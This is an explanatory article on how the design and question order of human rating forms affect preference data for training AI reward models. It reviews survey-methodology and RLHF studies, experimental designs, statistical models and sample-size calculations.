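Later results are mixed. Thorsteinson and Withrow had 153 students read 15 facts about each of four apartments. Students who spent four minutes listing reasons rated the apartments about the same as students who answered immediately or did something else first. The study was not a direct replication, and with only about 38 students per condition it could have missed a moderate effect. Thorsteinson and Withrow also cite a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine that measured accuracy against the results of basketball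 games, which are much harder to dispute than a jam expert's taste. People who gave reasons predicted the winners less well than people who relied on intuition.

The type of task may explain why the results differ. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. Checking what causes the new moon is analytic, while judging whether a ten-year-old would enjoy an explanation is probably more intuitive. The same form could therefore improve raters' judgment of accuracy and impair their judgment of tone.

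### Showing the claims without asking for scores

A form can also draw attention to a response's content without having raters score anything. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two responses into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface links similar claims across the responses and shows less relevant claims in lighter gray. In the moon task, B's claim about the Earth's shadow would get its own line, perhaps linked to A's explanation of the lit half. Raters can still read the full text, then choose the more helpful response.

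Each of 160 people compared five pairs with this interface and five with ordinary text, and the researchers counterbalanced the order. Accuracy was 66.3% with the claims and 61.6% without them (p = .03). The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who were fully confident in their answers. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the preference labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two ordinary responses. It therefore measures agreement with other people's unprompted verdicts, not with the truth. Shi and colleagues also removed pairs that required specialist knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about whether the claims help people catch errors. It does suggest that breaking a response into parts needn't pull raters away from ordinary preferences. The claims seem to have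 reduced careless or hurried answers, which would bring raters closer to the consensus.

The gain might not carry over to other material, because the study used only ten pairs. A 47-point improvement on one pair, with none on the other nine, would produce the same 4.7-point average gain. The statistical test shows that the gain would probably recur with new people, but not that it would recur with new pairs.

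Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model scored the helpfulness of each claim. Splitting responses into claims helped the most erratic simulated raters, but the benefit leveled off as the raters became more consistent. The researchers attribute this to the simulation treating every claim equally, a weakness it shares with adding up criterion scores. Real raters can skim the minor claims and concentrate on the important ones.

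The interface shifts some influence from the developer's list of criteria to the software that picks out and shades the claims. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it could introduce its own bias and say it is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people might analyze the claims without ever getting an overall impression of the text. A list of facts about the moon, for instance, would mostly leave out B's friendliness.

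### Steering raters on purpose

Some researchers influence raters on purpose. Every training algorithm assumes some rule by which people turn their goals into choices, and if raters follow a different rule, the algorithm infers the wrong goals. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes, whereas the usual remedy is to find a more realistic rule.

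Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for every coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. People could judge a clip by the points earned in it, or by how close the vehicle's moves came to the best possible ones. These two methods can favor different clips. For example, a vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination may earn more points during the clip than one that heads straight there but hasn't yet arrived.

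In one experiment, some people saw each clip's points and others saw a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but each group's choices moved toward the rule that matched its number (p < .01 for both, about 40 people per group). A rater's own criterion scores might likewise influence their choice without any instruction.

The researchers also tried methods that don't require knowing the true score. Teaching people a rule worked well in the same game. In a new game, training in the points rule still had an effect, but training in the harder rule did not, perhaps because it had tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some rules and settings but not for others. Following a rule more closely also did not always produce a better reward model. People taught the points rule followed it, but the models trained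 on their choices performed comparatively poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend this steering by arguing that it changes how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That distinction is clear in the game because the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth, and they could check whether a trained model played well. Raters judging an explanation of the moon haven't been taught how much a warm tone is worth. If a form raises the weight they give accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7, it may have helped them express what they already wanted, or it may have changed what they want. If preferences are constructed, there may be no fact about which of these happened.

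### What the reward model is for

A developer who wants to predict which story users will enjoy should look at preferences given without criteria, ideally by people who read the way users do. For that purpose, any shift the criteria cause is an error, even if the new choices look thoughtful. A form that asks only for an overall preference may also fail to capture what users like. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

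For medical or scientific questions, users often can't tell whether an answer is right. A reward model for such questions should favor accurate answers even when most people would pick a friendlier wrong one, so a shift toward accuracy is an improvement. Criterion questions can produce that shift, but an expert or a fact-checking program may work better than a crowdworker with an accuracy scale. A tutoring system needs a different external standard, such as what students remember a month later, which neither rating form measures.

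The same data can look better by one standard and worse by another. Suppose rating criteria first changes ten choices in 100, seven to the more accurate response and three to the less accurate one. Accuracy improves by a net four choices. But if users who read both responses without a rating form would prefer the abandoned response in eight of those ten pairs, agreement with user preference falls by a net six.

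Most chatbots both answer factual questions and write stories, so a developer may need different rating forms for different prompts. The moon explanation has to meet both standards, because it must be true and the child has to want to read it. A separate fact check could cover the claim about the Earth's shadow. Raters could then choose between accurate explanations without scoring anything first.

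## Study designs that detect or limit order effects

In the study reported in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (November 2026), ten volunteers rated two charts one at a time, saw them side by side, and then chose one or said they liked both equally. According to the paper, the ratings were partly meant to get people thinking analytically before they compared the charts. The researchers shuffled the charts but always asked for the ratings first, so their data can't show whether rating the charts changed anyone's choice. Testing that would have required a separate group who chose without rating anything.

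### The basic experiment

Survey researchers would study this order effect with a split-ballot experiment. For AI responses, they would first collect several hundred pairs. Question order is most likely to matter when the two responses are close and each is better at something, so the set should include many such pairs. An LLM judge can help find them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, one person's rating matched the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts when AI ratings of the two responses were far apart, but on only 49–52% when they were close. The set also needs ordinary pairs, because results from close pairs alone would overstate the effect on a whole dataset.

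Next, people outside the experiment measure how the responses differ. Fact checkers might count the errors, and a separate panel might score readability. In the analysis, "A" refers to the more accurate response in each pair. Raters don't see this label, and the form shows A on the left half of the time.

A computer then assigns each rater at random to criteria-first order, overall-first order or the overall-only control, and all three groups judge the same pairs. The overall-first form should show the choice by itself and lock the answer before any criteria appear. The instructions shouldn't mention the criteria until raters have to score them. Researchers should pay every group the same hourly rate because scoring criteria takes longer, and if impatient raters quit the criteria-first group, the groups are no longer comparable.

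Each comparison between two groups answers a different question:

| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Criteria-first and overall-only | The whole effect of adding criterion questions before the choice |
| Criteria-first and overall-first | The effect of scoring a pair before choosing instead of afterwards, among raters who (after the first pair) all know the criteria |
| Overall-first and overall-only | The effect of knowing the criteria and having scored earlier pairs |

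Suppose raters choose A 60% of the time when they rate the criteria first, 58% when they make the overall judgment first, and 50% in a control without criteria. In the criteria-first order, the criteria moved choices by ten points, eight of which came from knowing the criteria and having used them on earlier pairs. A study without the control would find only the two-point difference between the orders and might conclude that the criteria hardly matter.

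A British health survey shows how useful such a control can be. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Administration-order effects in head-to-head comparisons*, analyzed an experiment with two versions of a five-question health questionnaire, an older one with three answers per question and a newer one with five. Some of the 2,896 participants answered the newer version about halfway through an interview and the older one later, and others answered them in the opposite order. A control group answered only the newer version, in the later position.

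On the newer version, 35.4% of people reported no health problems when they answered it early, 37.9% when they answered it late without having seen the older version, and 50.7% when they answered it late after the older version. The later position therefore accounts for only 2.5 points of the rise, which could be chance, and answering the older version first accounts for the other 12.8. Cheng and Li needed the control group, which hadn't seen the older version, to separate the two effects.

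Two nearly identical questionnaires probably influence each other more than an accuracy question influences an overall choice. People who had seen the older version had answered five extra questions, so some of the 12.8 points could be due to the extra effort. The AI experiment would have the same weakness, because criteria-first raters spend more time on each pair before choosing. A fourth group could spend that time on something unrelated to quality, such as counting the paragraphs in each response.

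### Switching forms within a rater

Raters differ in how much they care about accuracy, and these differences add noise to any comparison between groups. A crossover design reduces this noise by having each rater use both forms, with half starting on each.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used a crossover to compare two ways of choosing survey questions. Crowdworkers compared policies for allocating scarce intensive care beds during the Covid pandemic. Each person answered ten comparisons picked by an algorithm and ten picked at random, with three short puzzles in between that were meant to clear their minds. The researchers randomized which ten came first and which policy appeared on the left. At the end, each person chose between two recommended policies, one based on each set of answers.

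The sequence made no detectable difference to this final choice (p = .43). But with only 94 people in one sequence and 99 in the other, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in a yes-or-no outcome.

Filler questions may not be enough to prevent order effects. Smith describes experiments in which even a long series of unrelated questions barely weakened an effect, although a meta-analysis by Tourangeau and colleagues found that such questions do weaken effects. A filler task such as a puzzle might make a rater forget a particular pair of responses, but it won't make someone who has scored accuracy 20 times forget that accuracy is a criterion.

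The usual analysis of a crossover study averages the two sequences. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) points out that this assumes symmetric carryover from one half to the next, which researchers often can't verify in advance. With criterion questions, carryover is probably asymmetric. Raters who start with the overall-only form carry little over to the criteria-first form, whereas raters who start with the criteria still have them in mind when they reach the overall-only form.

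Suppose 52% of raters choose A without criterion questions and 60% choose it with them, a true effect of eight points. Raters who start with the overall-only form go from 52% to 60%. Raters who start with the criteria go from 60% to only 57% when they switch to the overall-only form, because they still have accuracy in mind. The two sequences give effects of eight and three points, and their average, 5.5, is lower than the true effect.

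Researchers can test for carryover before they average, but *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, this test has less statistical power than the test for the effect itself. A study large enough to detect the effect could therefore easily miss carryover of the same size.

These problems don't rule out crossovers. In the 1970s, E. C. Poulton issued a general warning against designs that expose people to several conditions. Greenwald (1976) replied that researchers should moderate such cautions without abandoning them. Giving each person only one condition can also mislead. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated the number 221. The number 9 got the higher average rating, presumably because people compared it with other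 small numbers. This is less of a concern for pairwise choices, because every rater can compare the two responses directly.

The safest design for human raters is probably a one-way switch. All raters start on the overall-only form. After 20 pairs, a random half switches to the criteria-first form and the other half continues as before. The first 20 choices show how much each rater favored accuracy before the switch, and no one has to return to the overall-only form and try to forget the criteria. With an LLM judge, researchers can use every form on every pair, as long as each form is run in a separate call.

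Neither design shows directly whether a particular person changed their mind because of the question order, since people often change their answers anyway. Smith suggests asking both questions twice, keeping the order the same for some people and reversing it for others. If 68% of choices stay the same when the order is unchanged and 60% when it reverses, the extra eight points of switching are probably due to the order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers who can't repeat every item could repeat a small subset.

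### Analyzing the choices

The simplest analysis compares how often each group chooses A. A logistic model can also show why the shares differ. For rater i and pair j, it could be:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βF + γ₁a + γ₂r + δ₁Fa + δ₂Fr + λs + u(i) + v(j)

Here p is the probability that the rater chooses A, and the left-hand side is the same quantity as the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. F is 1 for criteria-first raters and 0 for the overall-only control. A's advantage over B is a in accuracy and r in readability, and s indicates whether A appeared on the left or the right. The last two terms are random effects, which allow for differences that the other terms do not cover. The rater's general leaning toward accurate responses is u(i), and any other appeal A has over B is v(j).

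The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights that control raters give to accuracy and readability, as in the weighted-sum model. The interaction terms δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in those weights when raters score the criteria first. In the earlier invented pair, A was two points more accurate and three points less readable. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other terms at zero, the right-hand side is −1, so 27% of raters choose A. If δ₁ is 0.3 and δ₂ is −0.3, the right-hand side rises to 0.5, and 62% choose A. The same change has no effect on a pair where A leads by the same margin on both qualities, so the result depends heavily on which pairs researchers include.

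The coefficient β measures any shift toward A that doesn't depend on the size of these advantages. It could be positive if scoring responses for accuracy leads raters to reject any response with an error, however small.

A significant interaction can appear even when raters' priorities haven't changed. If scoring the criteria only makes raters more careful, the weights on accuracy and readability could rise in proportion, say from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.9, so that accuracy still counts two-thirds as much as readability. Researchers should therefore check whether the ratio of the weights has changed, as well as their size.

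The values of a and r must come from the fact checkers and the separate panel, not from the raters in the experiment, because control raters never score the criteria and the other groups' scores may depend on the order. If the effect of the criteria varies across raters or pairs, the model must include random effects for that variation. Otherwise, the result will appear more certain than it is.

A simpler option is to keep the ordinary model but use standard errors that allow each person's answers to be related. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, who chose between proposals for regulating AI and also rated each one. These standard errors account for differences between raters, but not for the chance that a different set of AI responses would give another result.

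### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between 60% choosing A on one form and 55% on another. They want an 80% chance of finding it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If all choices are independent, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,529 choices

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

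Choices by the same rater aren't independent, since someone who cares about accuracy will favor accurate responses again and again. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one rater's choices are. If each rater makes m choices and the correlation is ρ, the required number of choices grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 choices per rater and an assumed correlation of .05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,980 choices, or 150 raters. Other numbers of choices per rater give these totals:

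| Choices per rater | Choices per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,529 | 1,529 |
| 20 | 2,980 | 150 |
| 50 | 5,280 | 106 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 91 |

The benefit of asking each rater for more choices shrinks quickly. Even with unlimited choices, each group would need at least 77 raters. The correlation of .05 is a guess that should be checked in a pilot study, because at .10 each group would need about 222 raters making 20 choices each.

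The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of pairs. Suppose the order effect averages five points but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of ten. With only ten pairs, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 3.2 points, however many raters take part. With 300 pairs, that standard error falls to 0.6 points. A group that makes 3,000 choices could judge each of the 300 pairs ten times.

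Researchers who split the pairs evenly between two kinds and want to detect a five-point difference in the effect between them need roughly four times as many choices as they would to detect a five-point effect overall. If the effect is five points toward A for one kind of pair and five points away from A for the other, the difference is ten points, and the original number of choices is about enough.

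Most existing experiments are much smaller than this. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of randomized trials, lists 229 people in each order for the Danish grant survey. If each person had made one pairwise choice, the survey could have reliably detected only differences of about 13 percentage points or more.

The full experiment would have three groups of 150 raters and produce 9,000 choices, or 3,000 per group. The hours needed depend mostly on reading time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators typically took 21 to 28 seconds to compare two paintings and 12 to 46 seconds to score one painting on five criteria. At those speeds, 3,000 choices would take about 20 hours without criteria and between 38 and 100 hours if raters also scored both items. At ten minutes per comparison, as in WebGPT, 3,000 choices would take 500 hours.

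### Why averaging the orders doesn't remove the effect

In counterbalancing, a developer gives half of the raters each order and pools the answers. This weights the two orders equally but does not remove the order effect. If 60% choose A in one order and 55% in the other, the pooled figure is 57.5%, which matches neither group. The corresponding reward differences are 0.41 and 0.20, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn a difference of about 0.30.

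Counterbalancing works better for response position than for question order. If each response appears on the left in half of the comparisons, any advantage of that position cancels out. The effects of question order may not cancel, because scoring accuracy first may push raters toward A, while choosing first doesn't push them equally far toward B. If 50% of raters would choose A without any criterion questions, the percentage choosing A is too high in both orders, and so is the average of the two.

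The health survey shows how misleading such an average can be. Among first answers, the share of people reporting perfect health was 16.7 percentage points higher on the older version than on the newer one. Among people who answered both versions, the gap was 1.3 points when the older version came first and 11.6 when the newer one did. Pooling these two groups gave a gap of 6.5 points, or 39% of the gap between first answers. Both orders understated the gap because answering one version first moved people's answers to the other closer to it.

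Counterbalancing still lets researchers compare the orders and check for an effect. Eckman and colleagues similarly say that shuffling the items people label doesn't eliminate order effects, but keeps one order from affecting everyone in the same way. Kern and colleagues, who found that none of their five versions of the tweet task was clearly best, suggest collecting labels with several versions. A model tested on labels from only one version may look better or worse than it is.

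### Effects that averages hide

Even a comparison of two orders can miss an effect that raises some ratings and lowers others. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which customers rated a service either before or after writing a review of it. Good service averaged 4.86 when the rating came first and 4.21 when the review did, while bad service averaged 1.87 and 2.24. Writing the review first therefore lowered ratings of good service by 0.65 points and raised ratings of bad service by 0.37, but the difference averaged over both is only 0.14. The exact figures are doubtful, because the midpoint of 3 suggests a scale from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation given for the 4.86 is too large for that scale. A written review differs from a set of criterion scores, but the same pattern could occur if scoring criteria made good and bad responses seem more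 alike.

An effect can also depend on how people answered the earlier question. Smith examined ten order effects and found that eight appeared only, or more strongly, among people who had given certain answers. One of the eight came from the marriage experiment in which people rated their lives as happier after the marriage question. The share who called themselves very happy overall rose from 47.5% to 56.1% among people with very happy marriages, but only from 8.8% to 11.5% among everyone else.

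An order effect can be just as informative when it doesn't depend on the earlier answer. Smith found that when the birth defect question came first, support for abortion for a woman who wanted no more children fell by 13.1 points among people who accepted a birth defect as a reason and by 12.8 points among people who didn't. The subtraction account predicts an effect only in the first group, since the others have nothing to subtract. The second figure comes from only 99 people, but it is further evidence against subtraction.

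In an AI experiment, the equivalent check would be whether scoring accuracy first helps A only when raters notice B's error. Splitting raters by their own accuracy scores is risky because the order may affect those scores and put different kinds of raters into each category. It is safer to split the pairs by whether the fact checkers found an error. Researchers could also ask all raters a few factual questions before the experiment and compare those who know the subject with those who don't.

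Order effects can also differ between groups of people. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* describes surveys in which Latino respondents, especially Spanish speakers, reported better general health after questions about specific conditions, while question order made no difference to white respondents' answers. A developer who tests a form on raters in one country or language therefore can't assume the result holds for others.

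### Comparing the remedies

A developer who can't run a large experiment still has to choose a form. Each option protects something different:

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the overall choice first | None | The choice can bias the criterion scores, and raters know the criteria after the first pair |
| Use separate raters for choices and criteria | Two groups have to read every response | No one can compare a rater's choice with that rater's own scores |
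| Put the questions on separate pages | A few more clicks | Raters still remember their earlier answers |
| Explain what "overall" includes | Almost none | The listed criteria may still get extra weight |
| Record the question order | Almost none | The effect remains, though others can look for it if the order varied |

Asking for the overall preference first is the obvious choice for a developer who trains only on pairwise choices. It is less suitable for finding a chatbot's weaknesses, because raters may adjust their later criterion scores to fit their choice. *The order of questions in a survey on citizen satisfaction* (Van de Walle and Van Ryzin, 2011) found that question order changed ratings of specific public services as well as overall satisfaction. Question order also changed which services seemed to matter most for overall satisfaction, so a city could have set different priorities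 depending on the order its survey used.

This bias can leave average scores unchanged. If raters add half a point to the accuracy score of each response they choose and subtract half a point from each one they reject, the average stays the same, but the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows by a full point. To detect the bias, researchers need another group that scores the criteria without making an overall choice. Ito and Kashima's statistical model may partly remove a shared impression from the scores afterwards, but it can't show what the raters would have chosen.

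Having one group score the criteria and another give overall preferences avoids both problems, because no one gives both kinds of answer. It is expensive to have two groups read every response, but a developer who wants the criterion scores only for diagnosis can collect them for a sample of the pairs.

The evidence on separate pages is mixed. *How does question order impact survey responses?* (Jones, 2024) describes a YouGov experiment in which 2,000 American adults rated the two main political parties. When the questions were on separate screens, people rated their own party about half a point lower on a seven-point scale if they had just rated the other party. When both questions were on the same screen, order made no significant difference. Jones recommends using a shared screen when researchers expect an order effect.

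Showing both questions on one page works better for two questions of equal standing than for a set of criteria and an overall choice. Raters can read the criteria before choosing, and they can go back and change their answers. The two orders would probably give similar results, but only because the criteria could influence the choice in both. Asking for the overall choice first, on a separate page with the answer locked, prevents the criteria from influencing a rater's first choice, but the rater will have seen them before making later ones.

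A form's instructions can clarify whether raters should count a quality they have just scored in their overall judgment. The lead-in experiments suggest that people respond to such cues. The instructions could read, "Consider everything that matters to you, including the qualities you have just scored and any that we didn't list." This should make raters less likely to leave accuracy out, and it reminds them of qualities that the form doesn't mention. It won't stop them from giving extra weight to whatever is fresh in their minds.

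Smith suggests checking how people understood a general question by asking them afterwards what they had in mind. In one British survey, people rated general driving standards more highly after a question about young drivers, perhaps because they then left young drivers out. An interviewer could follow up by asking which drivers they had been thinking of. Researchers could similarly ask raters whether they had counted accuracy in their overall preferences, preferably after the last pair so that the question can't affect later choices.

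Recording the question order can keep people from misreading the data later, though it doesn't prevent order effects. *Abrupt peaks in perceived risk of occasional drug use* describes sudden jumps in the results of a repeated survey after its organizers changed the question order. Someone unaware of the change could have mistaken the jumps for a shift in public opinion. Similarly, a developer who moves the criteria on a rating form between two versions of a dataset could mistake the effect of the move for a change in the chatbot or in what people want from it.

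### What to report

Since 2014, polling firms that join a transparency program of the American Association for Public Opinion Research have had to disclose the wording and order of their questions. Eckman and colleagues want AI developers to document their labeling tasks in similar detail. For preference data that include criterion ratings, a report should give:

- the full instructions and the exact wording of every question, ideally with screenshots
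- the order of the questions, which ones shared a page, and whether raters could change earlier answers
- what raters knew about the criteria before their first choice
- how the researchers assigned raters to each order, and how many started and finished
- the results for each order separately, before any pooling
- the source of any quality measures used in the analysis
- for every choice in the released data, an anonymous rater number, a pair number, the question order, the position of each response and the time taken
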